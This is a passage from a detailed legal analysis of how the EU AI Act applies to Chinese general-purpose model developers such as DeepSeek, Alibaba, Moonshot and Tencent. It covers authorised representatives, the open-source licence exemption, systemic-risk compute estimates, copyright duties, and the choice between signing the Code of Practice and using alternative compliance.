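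A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A developer without proper documentation may have trouble finding a representative, because a careful firm would not want a client it might have to report. Ending the mandate would also leave the developer without the representative that Article 54 requires.

A developer must appoint its representative before its model reaches the EU market, but it may not know beforehand that another firm's product will bring the model in, as with the phones in Spain. The developer can protect itself by appointing a representative early or by clearly excluding the EU. If it excludes the EU and another firm becomes the provider, that firm needs a representative only if it is based outside the EU.

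Article 54(6) exempts providers from appointing a representative for models released under a free and open-source licence, as long as the weights and the information on the model's architecture and use are public. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It applies to each model separately, so a developer with nine exempt models and one closed model on the EU market still needs a representative for the closed one. A licence that excludes whole countries, like Tencent's older ones, is unlikely to qualify as free and open-source.

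It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has appointed a representative under the AI Act. Article 54 doesn't require a provider to publish its representative's name, and the AI Office receives a copy of the mandate only if it asks for one, so the lack of a public announcement would be weak evidence that a developer has not appointed one.

A European contact in a chatbot's privacy policy isn't evidence of an appointment either. Friedl (2025) explains in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing that several EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act, require companies from outside the EU to have a contact point there. A GDPR representative deals with personal data and has no duty to check how a developer documented its model. One firm could do both jobs, but it would need a written mandate covering the tasks in Article 54.

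### How to work out who is responsible for a model

Five questions settle most cases:

1. **Is it a general-purpose AI model?** It probably is if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it generates language, or turns text into images or video. If it isn't, the rules for these models don't apply.
2. **Has it reached the EU market?** Check for an API, a cloud service, an app, downloadable weights, another firm's product, or internal use that affects people in the EU. If there is none, the developer has no duties as a provider yet.
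3. **Did the developer clearly exclude the EU, and has it kept the model out itself?** If not, the developer is the provider. If so, the provider is the firm whose product brought the model in.
4. **When did the model first reach the EU market?** If this was before 2 August 2025, the provider has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Otherwise its duties already apply.
5. **Is the provider based outside the EU?** If so, it needs an authorised representative, unless the open-source exemption applies.

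Tencent's Hy3, for example, generates text. VentureBeat reports that it has 295 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so Hy3 would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 0.8 trillion tokens. Developers of large models now typically train on many trillions. Tencent is the provider because it offers Hy3 worldwide and dropped the preview's restrictions. The model came out in 2026, so the duties already apply. Tencent is based in China, so it needs a representative unless Hy3 qualifies for the exemption. The Apache licence makes that possible but doesn't guarantee it.

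## Duties of open-weight models and of the largest models

Tencent's Hy3 and most other leading Chinese models may qualify for the Act's open-source exemption because their developers publish the weights. But the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and the largest Chinese models are now close to the threshold for that class.

### What the exemption removes and what it leaves

| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
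|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training-content summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's guidelines explain the exemption's limits. Public weights and a description of the architecture make a model fairly transparent, so the Act doesn't require separate documentation of it. But they reveal little about the training data. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model can see how many layers it has, but not whether DeepSeek's crawler ignored a newspaper's refusal to let AI companies use its articles.

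The training-content summary is meant to fill part of that gap. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the summary should list the large public datasets a developer used, name its web crawlers, state when they collected data, and give the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

The exemption disadvantages European companies that build on open models. They have no right under Article 53 to the information that the developer of a closed model would have to give them, so they must rely on what the open model's developer has chosen to publish.

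### The licence test

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence and, according to recital 103, may not charge for the model.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If it withholds any of these rights, the Commission doesn't consider it free and open-source. The guidelines list some terms that disqualify a licence:

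- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a requirement to get a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users;
- a requirement to buy a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A licence can require users to credit the developer, keep the copyright notice, or share modified versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A developer may verify who is downloading a model but may not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

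The original licence for DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, prohibited using the model to harm minors, a safety term the Commission would surely accept. It also prohibited all military use, which arguably goes further than the risk justifies because it would cover even an army hospital's appointment system. DeepSeek avoided the issue when it updated the model in March 2025 and switched to the standard MIT licence, which has no such terms.

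The Commission defines monetisation broadly. A developer loses the open-source exemption if it lets academics use a model for free but charges businesses, or if users must buy support to get access. The same applies if the model is available only on the developer's own platform and users have to pay or view paid advertisements. The guidelines treat compulsory collection of personal data like payment, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. A developer could therefore lose its exemption if its download page required an email address for marketing.

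Optional paid services are fine as long as the model itself remains free. This matters to DeepSeek and Moonshot, which sell API access to models that anyone can also download.

A developer must publish information about a model's use that covers at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. Chinese developers usually release a technical report and a model card (a page describing the model) along with the weights. A thorough model card should meet much of this condition, but uploading the weights alone would not.

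### How the Chinese licences fare

| Developer | Release | Licence | Does the licence pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | MIT | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5, open models | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | Probably |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5 | MIT | Yes |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences easily pass the test because they allow any use, including commercial use, and let people redistribute modified versions on their own terms.

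The open-source exemption is hardest to apply to Kimi K2.5. Moonshot added a condition to the MIT licence that requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the model's name. The guidelines allow developers to require credit, but not to impose restrictions that begin at a certain number of users, such as a duty to get an additional licence. A developer could refuse to grant that licence or charge for it. Moonshot's clause doesn't let the company do either, so it looks more like a demand for credit. The Commission could still disagree, since displaying a name prominently in a product's interface is a greater demand than keeping a copyright notice in a file. Moonshot would then need technical documentation and a representative even for a model below the systemic-risk threshold.

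The test has to be applied to each release because a developer's terms can change, as Alibaba's have. Its Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence, which is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. Alibaba then released the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. It has kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, so that model can't qualify. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are newer than the releases in the table and need to be checked separately.

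### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The argument for the exemption is that openness already provides transparency, but the duties for models with systemic risk are meant to prevent harm. A model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack is no safer because its weights are public. If anything, open release makes the harm harder to prevent, since a developer can't recall or repair copies that other people have downloaded. According to Recital 112, the AI Office particularly needs early notice of such models when the developer plans to release them openly, because compliance measures may be harder to apply afterwards.

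A model falls into the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. It can also put a model in the class by its own decision.

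The two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin long before a model is finished. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the model's total training computation before starting the main pre-training run, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If it doesn't, the developer must keep track of the computation during training and after release, and notify the Commission if the total is going to exceed that threshold. The notice must give the amount of computation to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

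It is less clear how this duty applies to a developer in China that hasn't yet decided to offer its model in Europe. The duty falls on providers, and a company that never places the model on the EU market isn't a provider. But a developer that always uploads its weights worldwide on release day would find it hard to argue that it had no plans to release the model in Europe.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and should supply evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

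A Chinese developer's best argument would probably be that its model trails the leaders. The Commission measures "most advanced" against the models that exist at the time, so abilities that counted as high-impact in 2025 might not in 2027. Making this argument could be commercially awkward, since the developer would have to tell the regulator that its model is not among the best while telling customers otherwise.

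Making the argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts it, the model leaves the class when the developer learns of the decision, and an openly licensed model should then regain the exemption. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

**Designation.** The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It uses this power in two situations:

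- A developer crossed the threshold and failed to notify. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision, and the Commission can fine the developer.
- A model is below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The duties then apply from when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months.

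The Annex XIII criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is a poor measure for open-weight models, because people who download the weights and run them privately don't register with the developer. A Chinese model could be widely used in Europe and still fall short of the threshold.

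### Estimating the training computation

The rule of thumb behind the estimate for Hy3 needs only two figures, both of which developers often publish:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter requires about six operations per token. Running the model forward takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

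The word "active" is important because most large Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the threshold.

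The same calculation for other models, using their developers' figures, gives:

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
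| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | more than 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 |

All six estimates are below 10^25, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's is so close that the model may well exceed the threshold. It would reach 10^25 at 34 trillion training tokens, and the formula leaves out some computation that the Commission counts.

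Kimi K3 is harder to classify because its total of 2.8 trillion parameters doesn't determine how many are active. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both use about 3% of their parameters for each token. If K3 does the same, it has around 84 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold after about 20 trillion tokens. Recent Chinese models have trained on more than that, so K3 is probably above the threshold, though this assumes it has a similar design. Alibaba has said that it trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, but it hasn't given the number of active parameters. The model would be above the threshold if it had more than about 46 billion.

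Under the guidelines, developers generally have to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, even samples the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used for all 100. This matters for reasoning models, whose training involves generating many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the successful ones.

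The count also includes earlier training. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2, which had already seen 15.5 trillion tokens, on about 15 trillion more. The estimate in the table adds the two, as the guidelines require. A developer that keeps training an exempt model after release could therefore push it over the threshold and lose the exemption.

Developers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the computation used to train a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. If a Chinese developer trained on the outputs of an American model, as the House committee alleges, it would not have to count the American company's training run, so its model could be more capable than its FLOP figure suggests. The Act addresses such cases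 by allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold.

DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which saves time and memory. This doesn't lower the model's total training compute, because the Commission counts every operation the same regardless of precision.

The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. For a reported figure of 9.4 × 10^24, that allows a true value of up to 1.2 × 10^25. A developer this close to the threshold would be wise to notify the Commission anyway, since a wrong estimate could lead to a fine and retroactive duties.

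### Why the threshold is not "70 billion parameters"

Writing in Huxiu, Zhang equates 10^25 FLOP with "about 70B+" parameters and concludes that frontier Chinese models of at least that size must meet all the systemic-risk duties. This is wrong because the threshold measures computation, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size.

A model that uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger, but it trained on 18 trillion tokens and stayed below that threshold. Zhang's 70-billion-parameter cut-off works even less well for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times that many parameters, but its training used only a third of 10^25 FLOP.

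A developer that relied on this error might give up an exemption it was entitled to, and a European customer might wrongly expect a full risk assessment for every large Chinese model. Hy3 has 295 billion parameters, but with 21 billion active it would cross the threshold only after about 79 trillion tokens, far more than any model in the table, so it is almost certainly below the threshold. Apache 2.0 passes the licence test, and Tencent's paid cloud access is optional, so Tencent probably doesn't need a representative for Hy3 as long as it has published enough about the model's architecture and use.

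### Copyright rules for models trained in China

Every provider needs a copyright policy, which mainly concerns an exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has opted out. If the rightsholder has opted out, the developer needs permission. The policy must set out how the developer will find and respect these opt-outs.

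Chinese developers presumably do much of their copying and training in China. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that Recital 106 of the AI Act applies the copyright policy duty even to data mining outside the EU, so that no provider gains an advantage in the European market by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

The objection is that copyright is territorial. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out that training is primarily governed by the copyright law of the place where it happens. Chinese law governs the copying of an article onto a server in Hangzhou. If EU copyright law doesn't apply to that copy, it is hard to see what a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright" would require for it.

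*All AIs on the EU* (2025) notes that the recital mentions an effect outside the EU but Article 53 doesn't. Recitals help to interpret a law's articles but don't have the same legal force, so a developer could argue that the recital adds a duty that lawmakers left out of the article.

The best reply is that the Act regulates access to the European market rather than copying in China. The EU often regulates how foreign manufacturers make products sold there, and a rule about how a developer collects training data could work similarly. On this view, the AI Office can penalise a developer for lacking an adequate policy even if no European court could hold the developer liable for the copying. This seems the more natural reading of the Act, which regulates providers wherever they are based. But Article 53's wording leaves real room for doubt, and the Court of Justice hasn't ruled on it.

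#### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice touches on the question. The Hungarian news website publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had used the publisher's articles to train the underlying models and to answer users' questions. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

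*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible. There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. He addressed training for completeness and concluded that the text-and-data-mining exception generally allows it.

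Cornelißen writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that Szpunar thinks the exception does not let developers take material from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or bypass technical protection. In Szpunar's view, they must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt. Even a sentence in a website's terms of use might be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Cornelißen adds that Szpunar points to the training-content summary as a way for rightsholders to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs.

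In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) also separately considers whether EU law can protect works against training carried out outside the EU. Neither the Court's press release nor Cornelißen's summary reports a conclusion on this. The question falls in the part of the opinion that Szpunar calls hypothetical, where he warns that some of his views are provisional. The judges could decide the case without addressing it.

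The opinion doesn't bind the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026.

#### A German ruling on training abroad

A Munich court took a stricter line in a case that GEMA, a German music collecting society, brought against the American music generator Suno. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, the court held that a model can infringe copyright even if its developer trained it outside the EU. If the model has memorised protected works and runs on servers in Germany, the memorised works are unlawful copies there. The court held the provider liable rather than the user, and rejected compliance with the AI Act as a defence.

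This reasoning largely avoids the territoriality problem because it concerns the copy in Germany rather than the copying abroad. It could apply equally to a Chinese developer that runs its model on a German server. The court also accepted jurisdiction over what Suno had done in the United States, but only collecting societies can rely on that jurisdiction, and only when there is a link to a German case. The judgment isn't final.

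The safest course for Chinese developers is to respect European opt-outs wherever they train, since they can't easily remove particular works from a finished model. For models that reached the EU market before August 2025, the Commission's guidelines don't require retraining where that is impossible or where information about the data no longer exists. The developer must disclose and justify such gaps in its copyright policy and its training-content summary.

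## How a developer that has not signed can show compliance

A Chinese developer that hasn't signed the Code can still comply with the AI Act, but it has to make its own case to the Commission. Under Article 53(4), the provider of a general-purpose AI model can show that it meets its duties in any of three ways:

- by adhering to an approved code of practice, which at present means the Code;
- by complying with a European harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers;
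- by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

Article 55(2) gives providers of models with systemic risk the same choice for their additional duties. A provider can also combine routes. xAI, for example, uses the Code for safety and other means for transparency and copyright.

Some duties are the same whether or not a provider signs the Code. Every provider must use the AI Office's template for its training-content summary. The Code covers only Articles 53(1) and 55(1), so signing it doesn't affect the duty to appoint an authorised representative or to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk.

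### Why there is no harmonised standard to follow

No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models seems to exist yet. According to the European Commission, the standards in preparation as of May 2026 were for high-risk AI systems. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, such as risk management and human oversight, none of which covered the duties of model providers. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back standards for general-purpose models because it wants to test the Code first.

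Article 40 of the Act allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus required it to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but included no such requirement for general-purpose models, so a standard for them is probably some time away.

On 12 July 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard for the quality management systems that the Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). Because it covers those systems, it doesn't give a model provider a presumption of conformity with Articles 53 and 55.

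The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission says that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's requirements for quality management. However, the AI Office may consider relevant technical standards when it assesses a provider's cybersecurity, accountability and governance, so a Chinese developer could include an ISO 42001 certificate in its evidence, although the certificate wouldn't prove compliance by itself.

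For now, then, the choice is between the Code and alternative adequate means.

### What the Commission expects from a non-signatory

The Act doesn't define "adequate" or list the documents a non-signatory must submit. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a non-signatory will have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance, for example through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Commission's questions and answers add that the provider must argue why its measures are adequate, so a folder of company policies wouldn't be enough.

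The guidelines don't prescribe a format or deadline for this report, but they suggest that one report won't be enough, because the AI Office will typically also want details of later changes to the model. For models with systemic risk, the AI Office expects all providers, including those that haven't signed, to report proactively.

A developer that departs from the Code doesn't necessarily breach the Act. For example, the Code sets a 14-day deadline for answering downstream providers, but Article 53 doesn't. A developer that takes three weeks could argue that those providers still understand the model well enough to meet their own duties.

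The amount of work depends on the model. If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the gap analysis would only compare the developer's copyright policy with the Code's copyright chapter, since the template already sets the form of the training-content summary. A developer whose model carries systemic risk has to work through all three chapters.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a possible starting point for the safety part. It matches measures in the third draft of the Safety and Security chapter with relevant passages from leading AI companies' public documents. A developer could use the same layout for its own documents, but it would have to redo the matching because the final Code has fewer commitments than the draft. It would also need evidence that it carries out its policies, which a comparison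 of public documents can't provide.

### A specimen gap analysis

A hypothetical lab in Chengdu releases a language model in December 2026. The model has 60 billion active parameters and the lab trained it on 35 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The lab publishes the weights under the MIT licence and sells API access. The model is above the systemic-risk threshold, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply.

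Suppose the lab already has a technical report, a model card and some internal safety tests, but has never prepared documents for a European regulator. Its gap analysis might begin like this:

| Duty | Document the lab could submit | Corresponding measure in the Code | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Internal file based on the technical report | Model Documentation Form | Little detail on data sources or energy use |
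| Information for downstream providers | Model card and integration guide | Relevant parts of the same form; further information within 14 days | Nobody assigned to answer European companies |
| Copyright policy | Written policy and crawler records | Respect opt-outs and paywalls; limit infringing outputs; handle complaints | No complaints contact; some data collected without checking opt-outs |
| Training-content summary | Public summary on the AI Office's template | None, since the template applies to everyone | Incomplete list of scraped domains |
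| Model evaluation | Results of capability and adversarial tests | State-of-the-art tests, generally with independent outside evaluators | No outside evaluators |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Safety policy and risk report | Safety and Security Framework and Model Report, submitted under Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | No criteria for unacceptable risk; safeguards that users can remove |
| Incident reporting | Incident procedure and log | Reports within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | Little information about downloaded copies |
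| Cybersecurity | Security plan for weights and servers | Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter | Weak protection of the weights before release |

The lab could close some of these gaps in a week by appointing someone to answer European companies and publishing an address for copyright complaints. According to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Code also requires a signatory to prohibit infringing uses in its terms or documentation. The MIT licence has no such prohibition, but the lab could add one to the model card without changing the licence.

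For other gaps, the lab would have to defend a different approach. Suppose it answers technical questions on a public forum, usually within three weeks. It could argue that this is adequate because every downstream provider can read the answers. The AI Office might accept this for routine questions but not for a security flaw that a hospital needs to understand immediately. A sensible lab would also offer a faster, private channel for urgent cases.

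The lack of outside evaluators is harder to defend. Anyone can test an open-weight model, but only after its release, so the lab would have a better case if it gave a few independent researchers early access. The Commission has said it will take into account that the market for external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent. This is a weak excuse for having no outside evaluation, though it might excuse an imperfect one.

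Incident reporting is also awkward because the lab can monitor its own API but can't see what people do with the weights on their own computers. It could follow public reports, give users a way to report problems, and argue that the Act can't require it to report what it has no means of knowing. Theft of the weights matters little once they are public, but the lab would have to report a theft that happened before their release.

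The most serious gap is in risk mitigation. A filter on the lab's API doesn't protect people from a downloaded copy of the model, and users can often train that copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. The lab would have to show that the risk is acceptable even without those safeguards. If it can't, it may have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the weights private, since rewriting the report won't help.

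### What a signatory gains

Signing has several advantages, but only two of them are in the Act itself.

| Advantage | Basis |
|---|---|
| The provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance | The Act, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) |
| The Commission considers the provider's commitments when it sets a fine | The Act, Article 101(1) |
| Supervision focuses on whether the provider follows the Code | Commission policy |
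| The provider can expect fewer requests for information and for access to its models | Commission policy |
| The provider can join the Signatory Taskforce | Arrangement between signatories and the AI Office |

The Commission can change its policy without new legislation, and its guidelines say that it may amend or withdraw them. The AI Office has the same powers over signatories and non-signatories, and has only said that it expects to use them differently. The guidelines say that non-signatories "may" receive more requests because the AI Office will know less about how they comply, so a non-signatory with a thorough report could reasonably hope for fewer.

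The advantage on fines is firmer but limited. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account, but doesn't require it to reduce the fine because of them. The guidelines say only that the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. They refer to commitments that the provider has implemented, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it should not expect a lower fine.

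*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. That is a fair prediction for companies that follow the Code, though neither benefit is guaranteed. Non-signatories may still receive leniency, because Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments that a provider makes during enforcement proceedings, and any fine must be proportionate.

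#### The Signatory Taskforce

The signatories set up the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the group met for the fourth time on 17 July 2026 and discussed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and its Copyright chapter.

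A seat on the taskforce could be quite valuable because much of the Code is general. Members can ask the AI Office how it interprets a vague measure, tell it what is impractical, and hear how competitors handle the same problem. Chinese developers have no seat, so companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral may shape interpretations that the AI Office later uses to judge Chinese models too. But the taskforce can't change the Act, and a non-signatory can still talk to the AI Office directly.

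### Why not signing isn't a breach

The Act doesn't require any company to sign the Code. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* shows that lawmakers expected some companies to decline, since it says providers should be able to use alternative means to show compliance if codes or standards aren't available "or they choose not to rely on those". The Commission therefore can't fine DeepSeek or Alibaba merely for not signing.

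A company that does not sign the Code breaks no rule if it meets its duties another way, but it may face extra scrutiny. The Commission has been fairly explicit about this, which gives companies an incentive to sign. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Not signing the code and submitting nothing is riskier. Under Article 53(4), providers who use neither a code nor a standard "shall demonstrate" alternative means of compliance, so a developer that shows the Commission nothing may be in breach even if its internal practices are excellent. It could argue that the Act sets no deadline, that the guidelines aren't binding, and that it need only demonstrate compliance when asked, but this would be much harder to argue after ignoring a request from the AI Office.

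Not signing doesn't make a company or its models "high-risk". In the Act, that term applies to AI systems and depends mainly on what they are for. A tool that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk whether it runs on Qwen or on a model from OpenAI, which has signed. Systemic risk is a separate category for models, based on their capabilities and reach. The AI Office may pay closer attention to a company that hasn't signed, but not signing doesn't change the legal class of its models.

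### What Meta and xAI did

Two American companies took positions that a Chinese developer could copy. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, and xAI signed one chapter.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). Meta had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI for stifling innovation (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

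If Kaplan is right that the Code goes beyond the Act, a company can do less than the Code requires and still comply, which is a good reason to choose alternative means. His complaint about uncertainty is a less convincing reason not to sign, because a non-signatory has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate, with even less guidance on what counts as adequate.

Companies with similar objections signed anyway. Google's Kent Walker complained about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that could expose trade secrets, but TechInformed reported that Google would sign. Google presumably found these problems easier to accept than the extra scrutiny that comes with not signing.

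xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. The European Commission states the consequence on its list of signatories: xAI must demonstrate compliance with the duties on transparency and copyright through alternative adequate means. xAI therefore signed the chapter with the most demanding measures and left out the two that cover documentation and training data. A Chinese developer that is comfortable with safety testing but worried about disclosing its data might find this attractive.

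It would be useful to see how Meta and xAI explained their alternative measures to the AI Office, but those explanations wouldn't normally become public unless the companies released them. Article 53(7) requires the authorities to keep information they obtain under the article confidential, including trade secrets. Chinese developers can make the same choices as the two companies, but they probably won't be able to use those explanations as a model.

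### How a Chinese developer could still sign

Chinese developers can still sign the Code, and the rules for signing don't mention nationality. A company signs by emailing the completed form to the AI Office, which also answers questions from companies that are still deciding.

Under Article 56(7), a provider without a systemic-risk model can sign only the Transparency and Copyright chapters, which cover the Article 53 duties. If it also wants to sign the Safety and Security chapter, the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models the chapter will cover.

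xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Act doesn't expressly provide for this, but the Commission accepted it. The Commission's guidelines also refer generally to opting out of chapters, so other combinations are probably possible. Signing only the Copyright chapter might make the most sense for a developer whose models all qualify for the open-source exemption, because the other two chapters cover duties it doesn't have. Nobody on the public list has signed only that chapter, so the developer should ask the AI Office first.

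A developer that signs now should have its measures ready, because the first-year leniency towards signatories is over. Signing also doesn't undo earlier breaches. If a developer released a model in March 2026 without a copyright policy, it has been in breach since then, even if it signs in December.

A developer could begin by showing compliance through alternative means and sign the Code later. Its gap analysis would show which commitments it already meets and what meeting the others would require. It could also sign and then withdraw if the Code proved unworkable, though a public withdrawal would probably attract more attention than never having signed.

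### Whether the alternative route is workable

The law expressly allows developers to show compliance without signing the Code. A non-signatory can use a gap analysis to compare its own measures with the detailed ones in the Code. The Digital Omnibus also made this route somewhat more secure by removing the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", which the Commission might have used to impose the Code on companies that had rejected it.

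Alternative means of compliance could suit open-weight developers particularly well, because they can't monitor or update downloaded copies of a model as they can one on their own servers. A non-signatory can propose measures that fit how it releases models, such as a longer period of outside testing before publication, whereas a signatory commits to the measures in the Code.

Signatories also have to guess, to some extent, what the AI Office will accept. Paul, Weiss saw "a lack of clarity" about what companies' safety frameworks should contain.

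The case against not signing is that it leaves a developer with more uncertainty. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to assess alternative means of compliance and doesn't provide for a certificate afterward. A developer could submit its report, hear nothing for months, and then learn that the AI Office considers a measure inadequate. The Commission also endorsed the Code, recommends comparing other approaches with it, and decides whether departures from it are acceptable. A non-signatory may therefore struggle to persuade the Commission that a very different approach is just as good. The law firm Paul, Weiss summed up the guidelines as "The Code is King" because developers that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

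To write a gap analysis, a developer has to study every relevant measure in the Code and either match it or justify the difference. This is much of the work a signatory does, but the developer does not get a signatory's benefits. Alternative means of compliance therefore save little effort, though they remain useful to a company that objects to a few specific measures.

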